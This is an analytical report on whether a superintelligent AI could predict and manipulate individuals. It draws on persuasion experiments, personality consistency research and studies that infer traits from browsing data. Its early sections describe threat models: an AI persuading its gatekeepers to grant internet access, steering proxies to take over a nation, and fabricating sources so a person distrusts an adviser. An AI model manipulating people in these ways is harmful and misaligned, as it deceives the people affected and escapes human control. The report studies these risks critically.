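# Could a Superintelligent AI Predict and Manipulate Individual People Near-Perfectly?

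## What is the claim, and what would "near-perfectly" mean?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. No one is known to have built one. Writers on the dangers of superintelligence often say it would be especially good at manipulating people. On this view, it would use data such as a person's messages, purchases and browsing history to work out what they are like, predict how they would react to anything it tried, and choose an approach that gets them to act as it requires. The strongest version of the claim is that this would work on almost anyone, for almost any purpose. Sceptics reply that people react too differently from one another, and too inconsistently from day to day, for any machine to do this.

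In this report, persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation means influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving them good reasons. A doctor who shows a patient the survival figures for an operation persuades without manipulating. A fraudster who invents a sick relative does both, and a company that hides the cancel button on its website manipulates without arguing for anything. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, notes that AI systems may persuade people even when nobody built them to.

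### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea an influential form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: social manipulation, hacking, strategizing, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the chapter, says an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, get support and encourage the courses of action it favours. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI on an isolated computer that persuades its gatekeepers to give it an internet connection.

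Bostrom's standard for a superpower is relative. To have one in social manipulation, an AI must be highly skilled compared with other agents, including the people it is trying to influence. This standard doesn't specify how often an attempt on a given person would succeed. A salesman who closes one deal in five is the best in the world if everyone else closes one in ten. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes, doubted more generally that greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but little control over what the mouse does.

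Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss a more speculative possibility in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starting from optical illusions. Designers can now make illusions that nobody could have invented fifty years ago, because scientists have since learned a good deal about how the visual cortex handles colour and motion. Nobody knows as much about how the brain stores memories or combines concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with that knowledge might devise "memory illusions", which make a person reliably remember an instruction that their boss never gave, or "reasoning illusions", which reliably produce an error of inference. They say "Maybe, maybe not" about whether an AI could do this, and set the possibility aside because, they say, their case for human defeat does not depend on it.

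The argument shows only that nobody can rule such illusions out, which isn't a reason to expect them. It also has little to do with understanding individual people. An optical illusion works on nearly everyone because human visual systems are so alike, so its maker doesn't need to know anything about a particular viewer. If reasoning illusions exist and work the same way, differences between people wouldn't protect them, and knowing someone's browsing history wouldn't help in creating the illusions.

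Other writers on AI risk also treat extreme manipulation as optional. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, summarises the case for it, then argues that even human-level AIs could defeat humanity without it, by coming to rival civilisation in numbers and resources. By contrast, Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), makes the claim central in a 2026 newspaper article that the university republished. He describes the brain as a complex system full of vulnerabilities. As evidence, he cites the AI company Anthropic, which reported that its model Mythos Preview became good at hacking without specific training for it, as a by-product of general gains in coding and reasoning. Ginis expects persuasion to improve in the same way. This precedent is a fair reason to expect progress, but it doesn't show how good AI persuasion could become.

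### The objection from human differences

The crude version of the objection, that everybody is different, fails because a good enough model can learn differences that follow from something measurable. Houses are all different too, and a decent statistical model prices them from their size and location.

The serious version concerns differences that the AI cannot infer from anything it has been able to observe. A person's reaction to a message depends partly on their general tendencies (some people agree to most things) and partly on the message's average effect on everybody. The rest is the person-by-message interaction, which is how this person's reaction to this message differs from what those two factors would predict. Manipulation tailored to one individual depends on this interaction. The target has never seen most of the messages the AI might send, and data about other people help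 only to the extent that those people resemble the target in the relevant respect. People can also be inconsistent. If someone answers the same question differently on Tuesday and Friday for reasons that no record captured, even a more intelligent forecaster would lack the information needed to predict the change.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a relevant dispute about biology. In 2006 Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which a superintelligence had to predict how certain proteins fold, and critics called the problem hopelessly complex. He replied that a mutated protein must usually resemble the original, since otherwise natural selection could not work, and that the problem therefore had regularities for intelligence to find. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs later found them. One could argue that human behaviour must have regularities too, because people get through the day by guessing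 one another's reactions. It surely does, which answers the objection that behaviour is hopelessly complex. But the comparison doesn't answer the more serious objection that a person is a single case that keeps changing, whereas a given protein mostly folds the same way each time and AlphaFold had a large archive of solved structures to learn from.

However, Yudkowsky's forecast covered only proteins that the AI had picked because they were easy to predict. This helps the other side's case, since a manipulator that can choose its targets has the same advantage.

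Some people think instead that human differences make us more vulnerable to manipulation. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reported that image alterations that fool image-recognition models carry over to human brains. He named targeted manipulation as one of his largest personal fears about AI, and imagined video, audio and text generated live and aimed at his particular brain. On this view, identical people would be safer because a single public warning about a trick would protect everybody. When people differ, each has a weak spot that general warnings may miss.

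Suppose that one appeal works only on people who are above the median in some trait, such as caution, and a second appeal works only on people below it. A persuader who sends everyone the same appeal, or chooses between the two at random, persuades about half of them. A persuader who can measure the trait without error can send each person the right appeal and persuade them all. Differences between people therefore help a manipulator only to the extent that it can detect them, so the two sides disagree about how much of this variation an AI could learn, and from what data.

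### Three claims that need separate evidence

The phrase "reads people", applied to an AI, can refer to at least three abilities. Trait inference is estimating a person's lasting characteristics, such as personality traits or values, from records of their behaviour. Response prediction is forecasting what a particular person will say or do when shown a specific thing. Steering is getting the person to do what the manipulator wants. Bostrom's label covers both psychological modelling and persuasion, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one ability for evidence of the others.

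Inferring a person's traits, predicting what they will do and changing what they do are separate abilities. Consider Tom, who owns a car that other people would like to borrow. A stranger goes through his bookshelves and bank statements and correctly concludes that he is generous and anxious. Generosity inclines Tom to lend the car and anxiety inclines him to refuse, so the stranger still can't predict his answer or change it. Tom's neighbour has asked him four times and been refused each time. She correctly predicts a fifth refusal without any theory of his character, but has no idea how to get him to agree. Tom's nephew has no theory either, and can't say in advance how Tom will take any particular request. He asks anyway, offers to fill the tank when Tom frowns, and promises to be back by ten when Tom still refuses, and Tom lends him the car.

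The nephew steers by feedback. He acts, observes the reaction and adjusts, without a full forecast in advance. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a related point about chess. A person who plays against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The supplement discusses humans forecasting an AI, which is the reverse of the present question, but in both cases a forecaster can be uncertain about the steps and still nearly certain about the result. People may not resemble chess opponents in this respect, because a chess player has to answer every move under fixed rules, while Tom can avoid responding by going indoors.

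### How much success the claim promises

Claims about steering also differ in strength. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* describes a scale of outcomes, from getting someone to buy a particular brand of toothpaste to getting military officials to attack a foreign country, and considers how consistently anyone can produce them. Both the size of the act and the share of people who would go along with it matter, but vague talk of "superpersuasion" tends to specify neither.

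The strongest version of the claim is that a superintelligent AI could get anyone to do anything. Reasoning illusions that let an AI control humans outright would give it this power, but Yudkowsky and Soares present them only as a possibility. This version is open to the objection from differences, and also to the suspicion that even the best-chosen words have limited power over anybody.

A middle version holds that an AI could get most people to act against their own interests or out of character. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* defends roughly this, arguing that without countermeasures, a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy" and outside the range of ideas their society accepts. For example, a person might come to distrust a longtime adviser because the AI has supplied evidence of betrayal. The post does not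 go as far as claiming that an AI could make people believe 1+1=3. In the mechanism it describes, the AI presents the lie in the same helpful form as everything else it provides, and half a dozen sources seem to confirm it, but all of them lead back to the same AI. This depends more on the victim relying on the AI for information than on the AI understanding the victim's psychology.

The weakest version of the claim is that an AI would persuade better than the best human persuaders. For a superintelligence, this is close to true by definition. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Soares defined superintelligence as an AI better than the best human at every mental task, and persuasion is presumably one. Present systems may already meet this standard in some settings. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans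 on policy issues and charitable giving. But the best human persuaders often fail, so an AI could outperform them without being near-perfect.

The weakest version of the claim might still be enough to do great harm. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could select several people as proxies and help them take over a nation, as some historical figures did without AI. The post also reports a friend's objection that people, unlike software being hacked, notice strange events and adapt, and that society pushes back. Whether or not the objection holds, an AI that can choose whom to work through, and can abandon attempts that fail, doesn't need near-perfect control over any one person.

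### What the measures mean

Persuasion studies usually report results in percentage points (pp), meaning shifts on a scale from 0 to 100. If people who read a message rate their support for a policy at 55 on average, and comparable people who did not read it rate theirs at 45, the message moved average opinion by 10 pp. Every reader could have shifted by ten points, or one in ten could have swung from complete opposition to complete support while the rest did not move.

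Studies that sort people into two groups, such as smokers and non-smokers, often report AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 50%. A model with a high AUROC can still be wrong about most of the people it picks out. Suppose ten people in 1,000 would agree to some reckless request, and a model predicts who would agree with an AUROC of 90%. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a list long enough to include five of the ten will also include about 35 people who would refuse. The list is a poor judgement of each person on it, but it is very useful to a manipulator looking for one accomplice, because one in eight people on it would agree, compared with one in a hundred overall.

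Most of the evidence on prediction comes as a correlation, r, which measures how closely predictions track outcomes across people. It is 0 when there is no linear relation and 1 when the relation is perfect. Values in between are easier to picture when converted into how often the predictor would place a person on the correct side of the median. Guessing gets this right half the time.

For normally distributed variables, the chance that a forecast is on the correct side of the median is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. When forecasts and outcomes are put on a standard scale with the median at zero, the outcome is Y = rX + √(1 − r²)·Z, where X is the forecast and Z is an independent error on the same scale. On a plot of X against Z, the points scatter evenly in all directions around the centre. One line through the centre separates high forecasts from low ones, a second separates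 high outcomes from low ones, and the angle between the lines is arccos(r). The forecast is on the wrong side only for points in the two wedges with that angle, which take up a share arccos(r)/π of the circle. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the formula.

| Correlation r | People placed on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
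| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.9995 | 99% |

In the toy case of the two appeals, a persuader whose estimate of the trait correlates with the real trait at r = 0.4 wins over 63 people in 100 instead of 50. That gain would be very welcome to an advertiser, but it is far from control. Even at r = 0.9, the predictor is wrong about one person in seven. If "near-perfectly" allows one error in twenty, the correlation has to reach 0.99. Even this test is lenient, because the predictor only has to tell whether a response will be above or below the middle, not what the person will say or do.

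Errors also add up when a plan has several steps. Suppose a scheme works only if ten successive reactions all fall on the predicted side, and the errors are independent. At r = 0.4, all ten predictions are right about one time in a hundred, at 0.9 about one time in five, and at 0.99 about six times in ten. Those odds apply to a manipulator that has to choose all ten moves in advance, not to one like Tom's nephew, who chose none of his in advance.

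## How differently do people respond to the same thing?

We can split a person's response to a message into an overall average and four departures from it. The first three, introduced in the objection from human differences, are the message's average effect, the person's general tendency and the person-by-message interaction. The fourth is momentary noise, such as the effect of a headache or a slip of the finger. Unlike the interaction, this noise would not recur if the same person received the same message under the same conditions.

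*response = overall average + message's average effect + person's general tendency + person-by-message interaction + momentary noise*

Tailoring means choosing or writing a message for one person using information about them. Any gain from it comes from the interaction between person and message. A person's general tendency adds the same amount to their response to every message, so it can't make one message work better than another. Differences in messages' average effects can, but they make the same message best for everybody. Noise changes which message works best each time, and nobody knows in advance which one it will be.

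Suppose a campaigner wants support for a new bus lane and has two leaflets, one about safety and one about cost. The table shows three people's support, from 0 to 100, after reading each leaflet, with noise left out.

| | Safety leaflet | Cost leaflet | Better leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 65 | 75 | Cost |
| Ben | 55 | 45 | Safety |
| Cara | 45 | 15 | Safety |
| Average | 55 | 45 | Safety |

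The overall average is 50. The safety leaflet averages 5 points above that and the cost leaflet 5 points below. Ann's general tendency is +20, Ben's is 0 and Cara's is −20. If only these leaflet effects and general tendencies mattered, Ann would score 75 after the safety leaflet and 65 after the cost leaflet. She actually scores 65 and 75, so her interaction is −10 for safety and +10 for cost. Ben has no interaction. Cara's is the reverse of Ann's, +10 for safety and −10 for cost.

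A campaigner who gives everyone the safety leaflet gets an average of 55. Giving Ann the cost leaflet instead raises the average to 58.3. Cara's interaction adds nothing because it favours the safety leaflet, which she would have received anyway. Without any interactions, Ann would still be far more supportive than Cara, but tailoring would gain nothing. So large differences in support between people aren't evidence that tailoring works.

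Day-to-day variation in people's answers makes the interaction hard to detect. Suppose each answer varies around the figure in the table with a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two answers in three fall within 15 points of that figure. A campaigner who tried each leaflet on Ann once would rank them wrongly about one time in three. Reducing that risk to one in twenty would take about a dozen trials of each leaflet, even if Ann never tired of them or remembered them.

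### How large each part is

The average effect of a political message is usually small. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues from a series of randomised experiments that nearly everyone shifts their views slightly toward the information they receive, even when they dislike it. In a draft of the opening chapter, Coppock (2021) puts the typical shift from an opinion article or a video advertisement at about five percentage points, with between a third and a half of it remaining ten days later.

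Coppock argues more broadly that information moves different groups in the same direction by about the same amount. In the strong form of this hypothesis, information has exactly the same effect on everyone, while in the weak form it never moves some groups toward a view and others away from it. He thinks the strong form is easy to refute, because a big enough experiment will always find some difference between groups. None of his own experiments contradicted the weak form.

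In one of them, which he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby, some participants read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax, and others read no article. Among policy professionals, the article moved Republicans 0.52 points towards the flat tax on a seven-point scale, and Democrats 0.29 points. Republican and Democratic professionals who had not read it were about 2.5 points apart, nearly five times the article's effect on Republicans and more than eight times its effect on Democrats.

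The same article moved Republicans in an online sample by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Coppock counts these effects as similar, and they do point the same way, but the Republican effect is about twice as large, a difference that would help a persuader choose between groups. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist John Sides asked whether a shift two or three times as large in one party still counts as parallel.

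The hypothesis also leaves out what Coppock calls group cues, which are messages about who supports a policy. When people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republican support for it usually rises and Democratic support falls. A persuader needs to know only a person's party to exploit this difference. Sides and another critic, Eunji Kim, objected that most real political messages contain such cues. Their objection limits how far Coppock's results extend to ordinary politics, but it doesn't show that people respond very differently to the arguments themselves.

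Responses to political advertising appear more uniform. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Effects varied across experiments with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, little more than chance would produce. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside the states where the race was close. The researchers looked for large effects that cancel out between groups and produce a small average, and found none among the groups they compared.

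General tendencies are much larger. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) reports how people rated a series of messages from a language model, some of them written to express a personality. Depending on the question, stable differences between raters accounted for 54–82% of the variation. The remaining 18–46% includes differences between messages, interactions and noise. Ratings are an uncertain guide to persuasion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites earlier experiments on charitable giving that changed how much people trusted an AI, and how empathetic they found it, without consistently changing how much they gave.

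*Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026), a marketing study, measured actions instead, using two years of text-message offers from a telephone company to about 580,000 customers. Each week the company randomly chose which eligible customers would get an offer, and the average customer went through this 28 times. These repeated trials let the researchers estimate how much offers in general changed each customer's spending. About 61% of the variation in these effects, measured in standard deviations, came from lasting differences between customers that the company's records did not explain. Another 30% came from differences in past phone use and past exposure to offers, 6% from the design of the campaign, and the rest from the week. The researchers caution that uncertainty about individual customers may inflate the 61% figure.

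Their model contains no term for how well a particular campaign suits a particular customer, so any such fit was counted as error. The result therefore shows that some people respond more to offers of any kind, which helps a company decide whom to contact but not what to say. In a simulation on held-out data, contacting only the customers whom the model expected to respond reduced the share contacted from 80% to 50% and raised revenue by 1.1%. Most of the gain came from differences in responsiveness that showed up only in customers' reactions to earlier offers.

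Questionnaires seem to detect this kind of responsiveness poorly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a questionnaire to measure participants' susceptibility to persuasion before an AI tried to change their answers to problems in subjects such as physics and logic. Within single experiments, the scores predicted the AI's success weakly and inconsistently. Across three experiments combined, the AI's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in score. If the AI succeeded half the time on average, it would succeed about 54% of the time with a fairly susceptible person and 46% with a fairly resistant one. Expertise in the subject did not reliably protect participants.

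### Why nobody can observe an individual effect

These figures for individuals are all estimates based on comparisons with other people or other times. The effect of a message on Ann is the difference between what she does after reading it and what she would have done at the same moment without it. Nobody can observe both, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A textbook chapter, *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of a patient named Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment and one more year with a new operation. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors never learn how long she would have lived after the operation.

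Researchers usually get around this by assigning people to messages at random and comparing the group averages, which gives a trustworthy estimate of the average effect. But Holland points out that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to any particular person, no matter how carefully researchers estimate it.

Suppose researchers show appeal A to a random half of a large group and appeal B to the other half, and 50% of each half says yes. The table shows two populations that would both produce this result.

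| | Nobody is affected by the choice | Everyone is affected by the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Would say yes to either appeal | 50% | 0% |
| Would say no to either appeal | 50% | 0% |
| Would say yes only to A | 0% | 50% |
| Would say yes only to B | 0% | 50% |
| *Yes to A in the experiment* | 50% | 50% |
| *Yes to B in the experiment* | 50% | 50% |
| *Yes if each person gets the better appeal* | 50% | 100% |

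Any mixture of the two populations fits the results equally well. A larger sample would only make the two 50% figures more precise. Perfect tailoring could gain nothing or win over everyone, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

Knowing something about the people can narrow the range. If 80% of cautious people say yes to A and 20% to B, while everyone else does the reverse, a persuader who can recognise caution will get at least 80%. If the two groups give identical results, that shows only that caution doesn't matter. So Coppock's findings cannot settle the question for individuals, because two parties can move by the same average amount while their members differ greatly in ways nobody thought to measure. Jamie Druckman, one of his critics, noted that Coppock's book does not explore differences in people's ability and motivation to think about a message.

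Statistical models that report individual effects face the same limit. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) estimated how much each participant in a field study reduced their use of electricity and hot water. The model predicted savings for 76.7% of participants with one kind of nudge and 55.2% with the other. Nobody saw how much a participant would have used without the nudge, so each participant's estimate is a forecast based on people with similar characteristics. Two participants with the same characteristics would get the same forecast even if one had cut their use and the other had ignored the nudge.

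### Why repeated trials only partly help

Medical trials can partly solve this problem by giving the same patients each drug more than once, which the statistician Stephen Senn has argued is necessary to show that patients differ in their response. If 70% of patients improve on a headache pill, the pill may always work for 70% of people, or it may work for everyone 70% of the time. Distinguishing the two takes repeated rounds of treatment, because only in the first case do the same people keep improving.

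To apply the method to the two leaflets, a researcher would give each person both leaflets in one round and both again in another. For each round, the researcher would subtract the person's score after the cost leaflet from their score after the safety leaflet. This removes the person's general tendency and leaves the difference between the leaflets' average effects, which is the same for everyone, plus the person's interaction and some noise. Since the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the other, if the same people tend to have high differences in both rounds, the interaction must be the cause. In a large population with the same spread of interactions as Ann, Ben and Cara, and the same daily noise of 15 points, the differences in the two rounds would correlate at about 0.37.

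This reasoning needs two assumptions that Holland spells out. The person's response must not depend on when the trial takes place, and the first trial must not affect the next. A light switch meets both conditions, and many drugs come close if the doctor leaves enough time for the body to clear them.

Persuasion violates the second assumption almost by definition, because a successful message changes the person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with an AI, which lasted about nine minutes on average, remained a month later. Someone who has heard the safety argument also has it in mind when they hear the cost argument, and may recognise the next leaflet as another attempt by the same campaign. Similarly, Ebbes and colleagues found that customers responded less to commercial offers as the offers accumulated,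 and that it took more than eight weeks without one for their responsiveness to approach its original level.

A researcher can avoid some of this by repeating a type of message on unrelated subjects, rather than repeating a single argument. If Ann is persuaded by cost arguments about buses, schools and hospitals, she probably has a lasting susceptibility to cost arguments. But this result is about a type of message, and applying it to a new message of that type requires a further assumption.

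Data that follow the same people over time are becoming available. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a collection of conversations in which each participant discussed one topic with one AI model over four weeks. It can help show whether some people remain easier to persuade than others. Because no participant switched topic or model, it cannot show whether a different combination would have persuaded them more.

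### How much one person varies

Psychologists have argued for decades about how consistent people are. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed attempts to use personality tests to predict behaviour in particular situations. The correlations seldom rose above about 0.3, which is enough to place 60% of people on the correct side of the median, compared with 50% by guessing. Behaviour in one situation often predicted behaviour in another no better. Mischel concluded that broad traits such as honesty or sociability were poor predictors of what a person would do next.

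William Fleeson later explained how traits could be real despite this. For a 2001 paper, he had people rate their own behaviour several times a day for two weeks or more. The typical participant was sometimes talkative and sometimes quiet, and varied about as much from hour to hour as people differ from one another on average. But each participant's average was very stable. Fleeson therefore treated a trait as a distribution of behaviour, with a wide spread around a centre that differs from person to person. Self-ratings may exaggerate the spread.

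The two findings are compatible because average behaviour is more predictable than behaviour on a single occasion. If a person's behaviour on one occasion correlates at r with their behaviour on another, the average of n occasions correlates with the average of another n at nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.3, averages over 30 occasions correlate at 0.93. A single occasion remains hard to predict, since even a person's exact long-run average would correlate with it at only √0.3, or 0.55. It is therefore much easier to predict how Ann will vote over a lifetime than to get her to open a particular door on Thursday.

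Some of this variation may be predictable. A man who is talkative with friends and silent with his boss looks inconsistent until an observer notes who else is in the room. Interactionist psychologists have proposed that personality consists largely of such differences in how people react to situations. If so, some of what researchers record as noise is a stable pattern that they lack the information to see.

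### The reliability ceiling

Inconsistency sets a limit on how well anyone can score when predicting people. Test-retest reliability is how closely people's answers agree with their own answers to the same questions at a later date. If a forecast and an outcome both contain random error, the highest correlation they can reach is

*r ≤ √(reliability of predictor × reliability of outcome)*

This is because only the stable part of each measure can contribute to the correlation. A measure's reliability is the stable part's share of its variance, and the square root of the reliability is the measure's correlation with its own stable part. Even if the two stable parts match perfectly, error in both measures reduces the correlation between them to the product of the two square roots.

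The next table gives the ceiling for a predictor with no error of its own and for one with a reliability of 0.8, which would be respectable for a personality questionnaire. The percentages are the share of people the best possible forecast would place on the correct side of the median.

| Reliability of the outcome | Ceiling with an error-free predictor | Ceiling with a predictor of reliability 0.8 |
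|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 (68%) | 0.49 (66%) |
| 0.5 | 0.71 (75%) | 0.63 (72%) |
| 0.65 | 0.81 (80%) | 0.72 (76%) |
| 0.8 | 0.89 (85%) | 0.80 (80%) |
| 0.98 | 0.99 (95%) | 0.89 (85%) |

Even a predictor with no error of its own would be wrong about more than one person in twenty unless the outcome had a reliability of at least 0.98. Few measures of human attitudes or behaviour are that consistent.

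A predictor can still do better than a person's own earlier answer. If people's answers correlate at 0.65 over two weeks, a forecaster who knew the stable part of each person's answer exactly would make predictions that correlate at 0.81 with the second answer, because those predictions would lack the noise in the first answer. This matters for digital twins, language models that answer as one real person would, because researchers often score them against that person's own consistency.

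Tailoring depends on predicting the difference between a person's responses to two messages, and the ceiling for that prediction is lower. Suppose responses to messages A and B each have a reliability of 0.8, and correlate at 0.7 because people who like one tend to like the other. If each response has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. Noise accounts for 0.4 of this, with 0.2 from each response. Only a third of the variance in the difference is stable, so the ceiling falls to √(1/3), or 0.58. A forecaster could therefore predict people's responses well but still be poor at predicting which message would work better on them.

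All these ceilings depend on what the predictor can observe. Two-week consistency counts everything that changes within two weeks as error, including moods, quarrels, lost sleep and bad news. Suppose 65% of the variance in an answer is stable, 25% depends on the person's state that day and 10% is momentary variation that nothing records. A forecaster who knows only the stable part can reach a correlation of 0.81. One who also knows the person's state that day can reach √0.9, or 0.95, and place 90% of people on the correct side of the median instead of 80%. The forecaster would have to observe the person at the time, because even a complete record of last month reveals little about how they slept last night.

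## What does a browsing history reveal about a person?

A browsing history is a list of the websites a person visited, usually with the time of each visit. How much it contains depends on who keeps it. *When Simpler Data Does Not Imply Less Information* (Park, Matic and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes four levels of access to a phone's web traffic: the times of its connections, the addresses it contacted, the topics of those sites, and the content of the pages. A browser has access to all four. An internet provider that carries encrypted traffic normally sees no more than the domain, the part of the address that names the site, such as wikipedia.org.

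Most of the research on what these records reveal concerns trait inference, and most of it has had only domains to work with.

### From visits to traits

Researchers usually start with a table that has a row for each person, a column for each site, and the number of visits in each cell. Ann's row might contain 212 visits to a weather site, 40 to a newspaper, 3 to a Bible-reading site and zeros almost everywhere else. If the table has too many columns, researchers compress it, either by adding up visits to sites of the same kind or by finding components, which are groups of sites that tend to attract the same people. The participants also fill in a questionnaire, and researchers use a program to look for patterns in the table that go with high or low scores on it.

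Finally, the researchers test the program on people whose answers it has not seen, because a table with more columns than people will always contain some pattern that fits the scores by chance.

*Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to 7,633 Americans. About two-thirds shared a month of desktop browsing, and the rest shared a month of phone use. The researchers gave each domain or app its own column in the data and fitted a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions about their visits. They divided the participants into fifths and tested the program on each fifth after training it on the other four.

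The next table gives the AUROC for each characteristic; random guessing would score 50%. The moral foundations are five concerns that people weigh when judging right and wrong: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The values are broader goals in life, such as security, achievement or tradition.

| Characteristic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gender | 90% |
| Ethnicity | 74% |
| Having children | 72% |
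| Age, in six bands | 71% |
| Democrat or Republican | 70% |
| Moral foundations | 58–67% |
| Smoking | 64% |
| Basic values | about 60% |
| Income | 60% |
| Education | 59% |

Some of the strongest clues were fairly obvious. Pinterest was among the best indicators of gender, and Bible apps were among the best indicators of a concern for purity. Readers of the Huffington Post tended to care less about authority.

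Kalimeri and colleagues split each psychological score at its median, so we can convert these figures into the correlations used elsewhere in this report. If predictions and scores both follow bell curves, AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2), where r is the correlation between them. Results for the moral foundations then range from r = 0.18 for fairness (an AUROC of 58%) to r = 0.37 for purity (67%). Correlations of this size put between 56 and 62 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. Inconsistent answers to the questionnaire explain little of the gap between these results and perfect prediction. If we take the agreement among the questionnaire's own items as its reliability, a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of at least 0.85.

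More browsing data of the same kind probably wouldn't have improved the predictions much. Kalimeri and colleagues took the 1,210 desktop users who had visited at least 200 domains and gave the program only each person's most-visited sites, gradually increasing the number of sites. Accuracy improved little beyond about 40 domains. The rest of a person's browsing may reveal little more about their character, or a random forest trained on fewer than a thousand people may have been unable to make use of it.

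### Political attitudes and openness

Politics might show up more clearly, since people choose their newspapers partly for their politics. *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data* (Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,003 Germans, whose browsers logged 19 million visits between March and June 2019. Participants answered 15 questions on subjects such as immigration, climate change, trust in the police and satisfaction with democracy.

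The visits covered 96,093 domains, nearly a hundred per participant, so the researchers grouped them into a few dozen categories such as shopping, news, gambling and travel. Their best program, again a random forest, reached a median correlation of 0.15 for interest in politics and 0.13 for support for a democratic system. The other 13 correlations were not reliably different from zero, and the result for democracy disappeared under a stricter test. R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain, was close to zero and often negative. A negative value means that the program did worse on new people than if it had predicted the average answer for everyone. The same programs predicted gender and age much better, so the data did contain some useful information.

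Grouping sites into categories probably threw away some political information. The tabloid *Bild* and the broadsheet *Die Welt* both counted as news, so the program couldn't tell which one a person read. Kalimeri and colleagues kept such sites separate, and Fox News and the Huffington Post were among their most useful predictors. That may be part of why they scored 70% at telling Democrats from Republicans, though it may also have helped that American parties are easier to tell apart than shades of opinion about the European Union. But Kirkizh and colleagues had data on only 1,003 people. If they had kept every site separate, the table would have included thousands of sites that hardly anyone had visited, and the program would have had too few examples to learn from.

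Searches might reveal more than visits because people type them in their own words. *Individual Text Corpora Predict Openness, Interests, Knowledge and Level of Education* (Hofmann, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the Google histories of 214 German speakers, which went back to 2015 on average. The researchers collected the text of the pages behind each history, about five million words per person. They trained a small language model, word2vec, on each person's text and measured how close the text's most common words were in meaning to words that describe personality, such as "wise" or "withdraw". A second program used these measurements to predict each person's openness to experience, which includes curiosity and artistic interests.

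The predictions explained 35% of the variation in openness (r = 0.59). That would be impressive if it held up, but it comes from one version of the program tested on 35 people. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.8. When the researchers trained the same program 100 times from different random starting points, the average correlation in the test was 0.28. Averaging the 100 programs' predictions explained 20% of the variation. The researchers had also used everyone's scores, including those of the 35 test participants, to choose the most useful words. They think this is unlikely to have affected the result, but they can't rule it out. They estimate that stable results would need about 500 participants.

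### What language models add

Random forests date from 2001 and word2vec from 2013, and a modern language model has an advantage over both. A random forest has no information about what a site contains, so it can learn what a visit implies only from participants who visited the same site and filled in the questionnaire. A language model was trained on text about a great many sites. It can infer that a regular visitor to a forum for users of insulin pumps has diabetes, or looks after somebody who does, even if nobody in the study ever visited the forum. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) describes how researchers put a record of someone's viewing, buying or browsing into a language model's prompt and ask for a written profile, which can include personality.

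Two recent studies report high accuracy, but their users were simulated. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard et al., 2025) examines AI research agents, programs that answer a question by visiting dozens of websites on the user's behalf. From the domains that the agents contacted over several sessions, a language model inferred up to 19 of 32 user traits. The users were personas that supplied the agents with questions. A persona's traits directly shape its questions, whereas a real person can be deeply religious for years without researching religion. The agents also visited 70 to 140 domains per question, far more than a person would.

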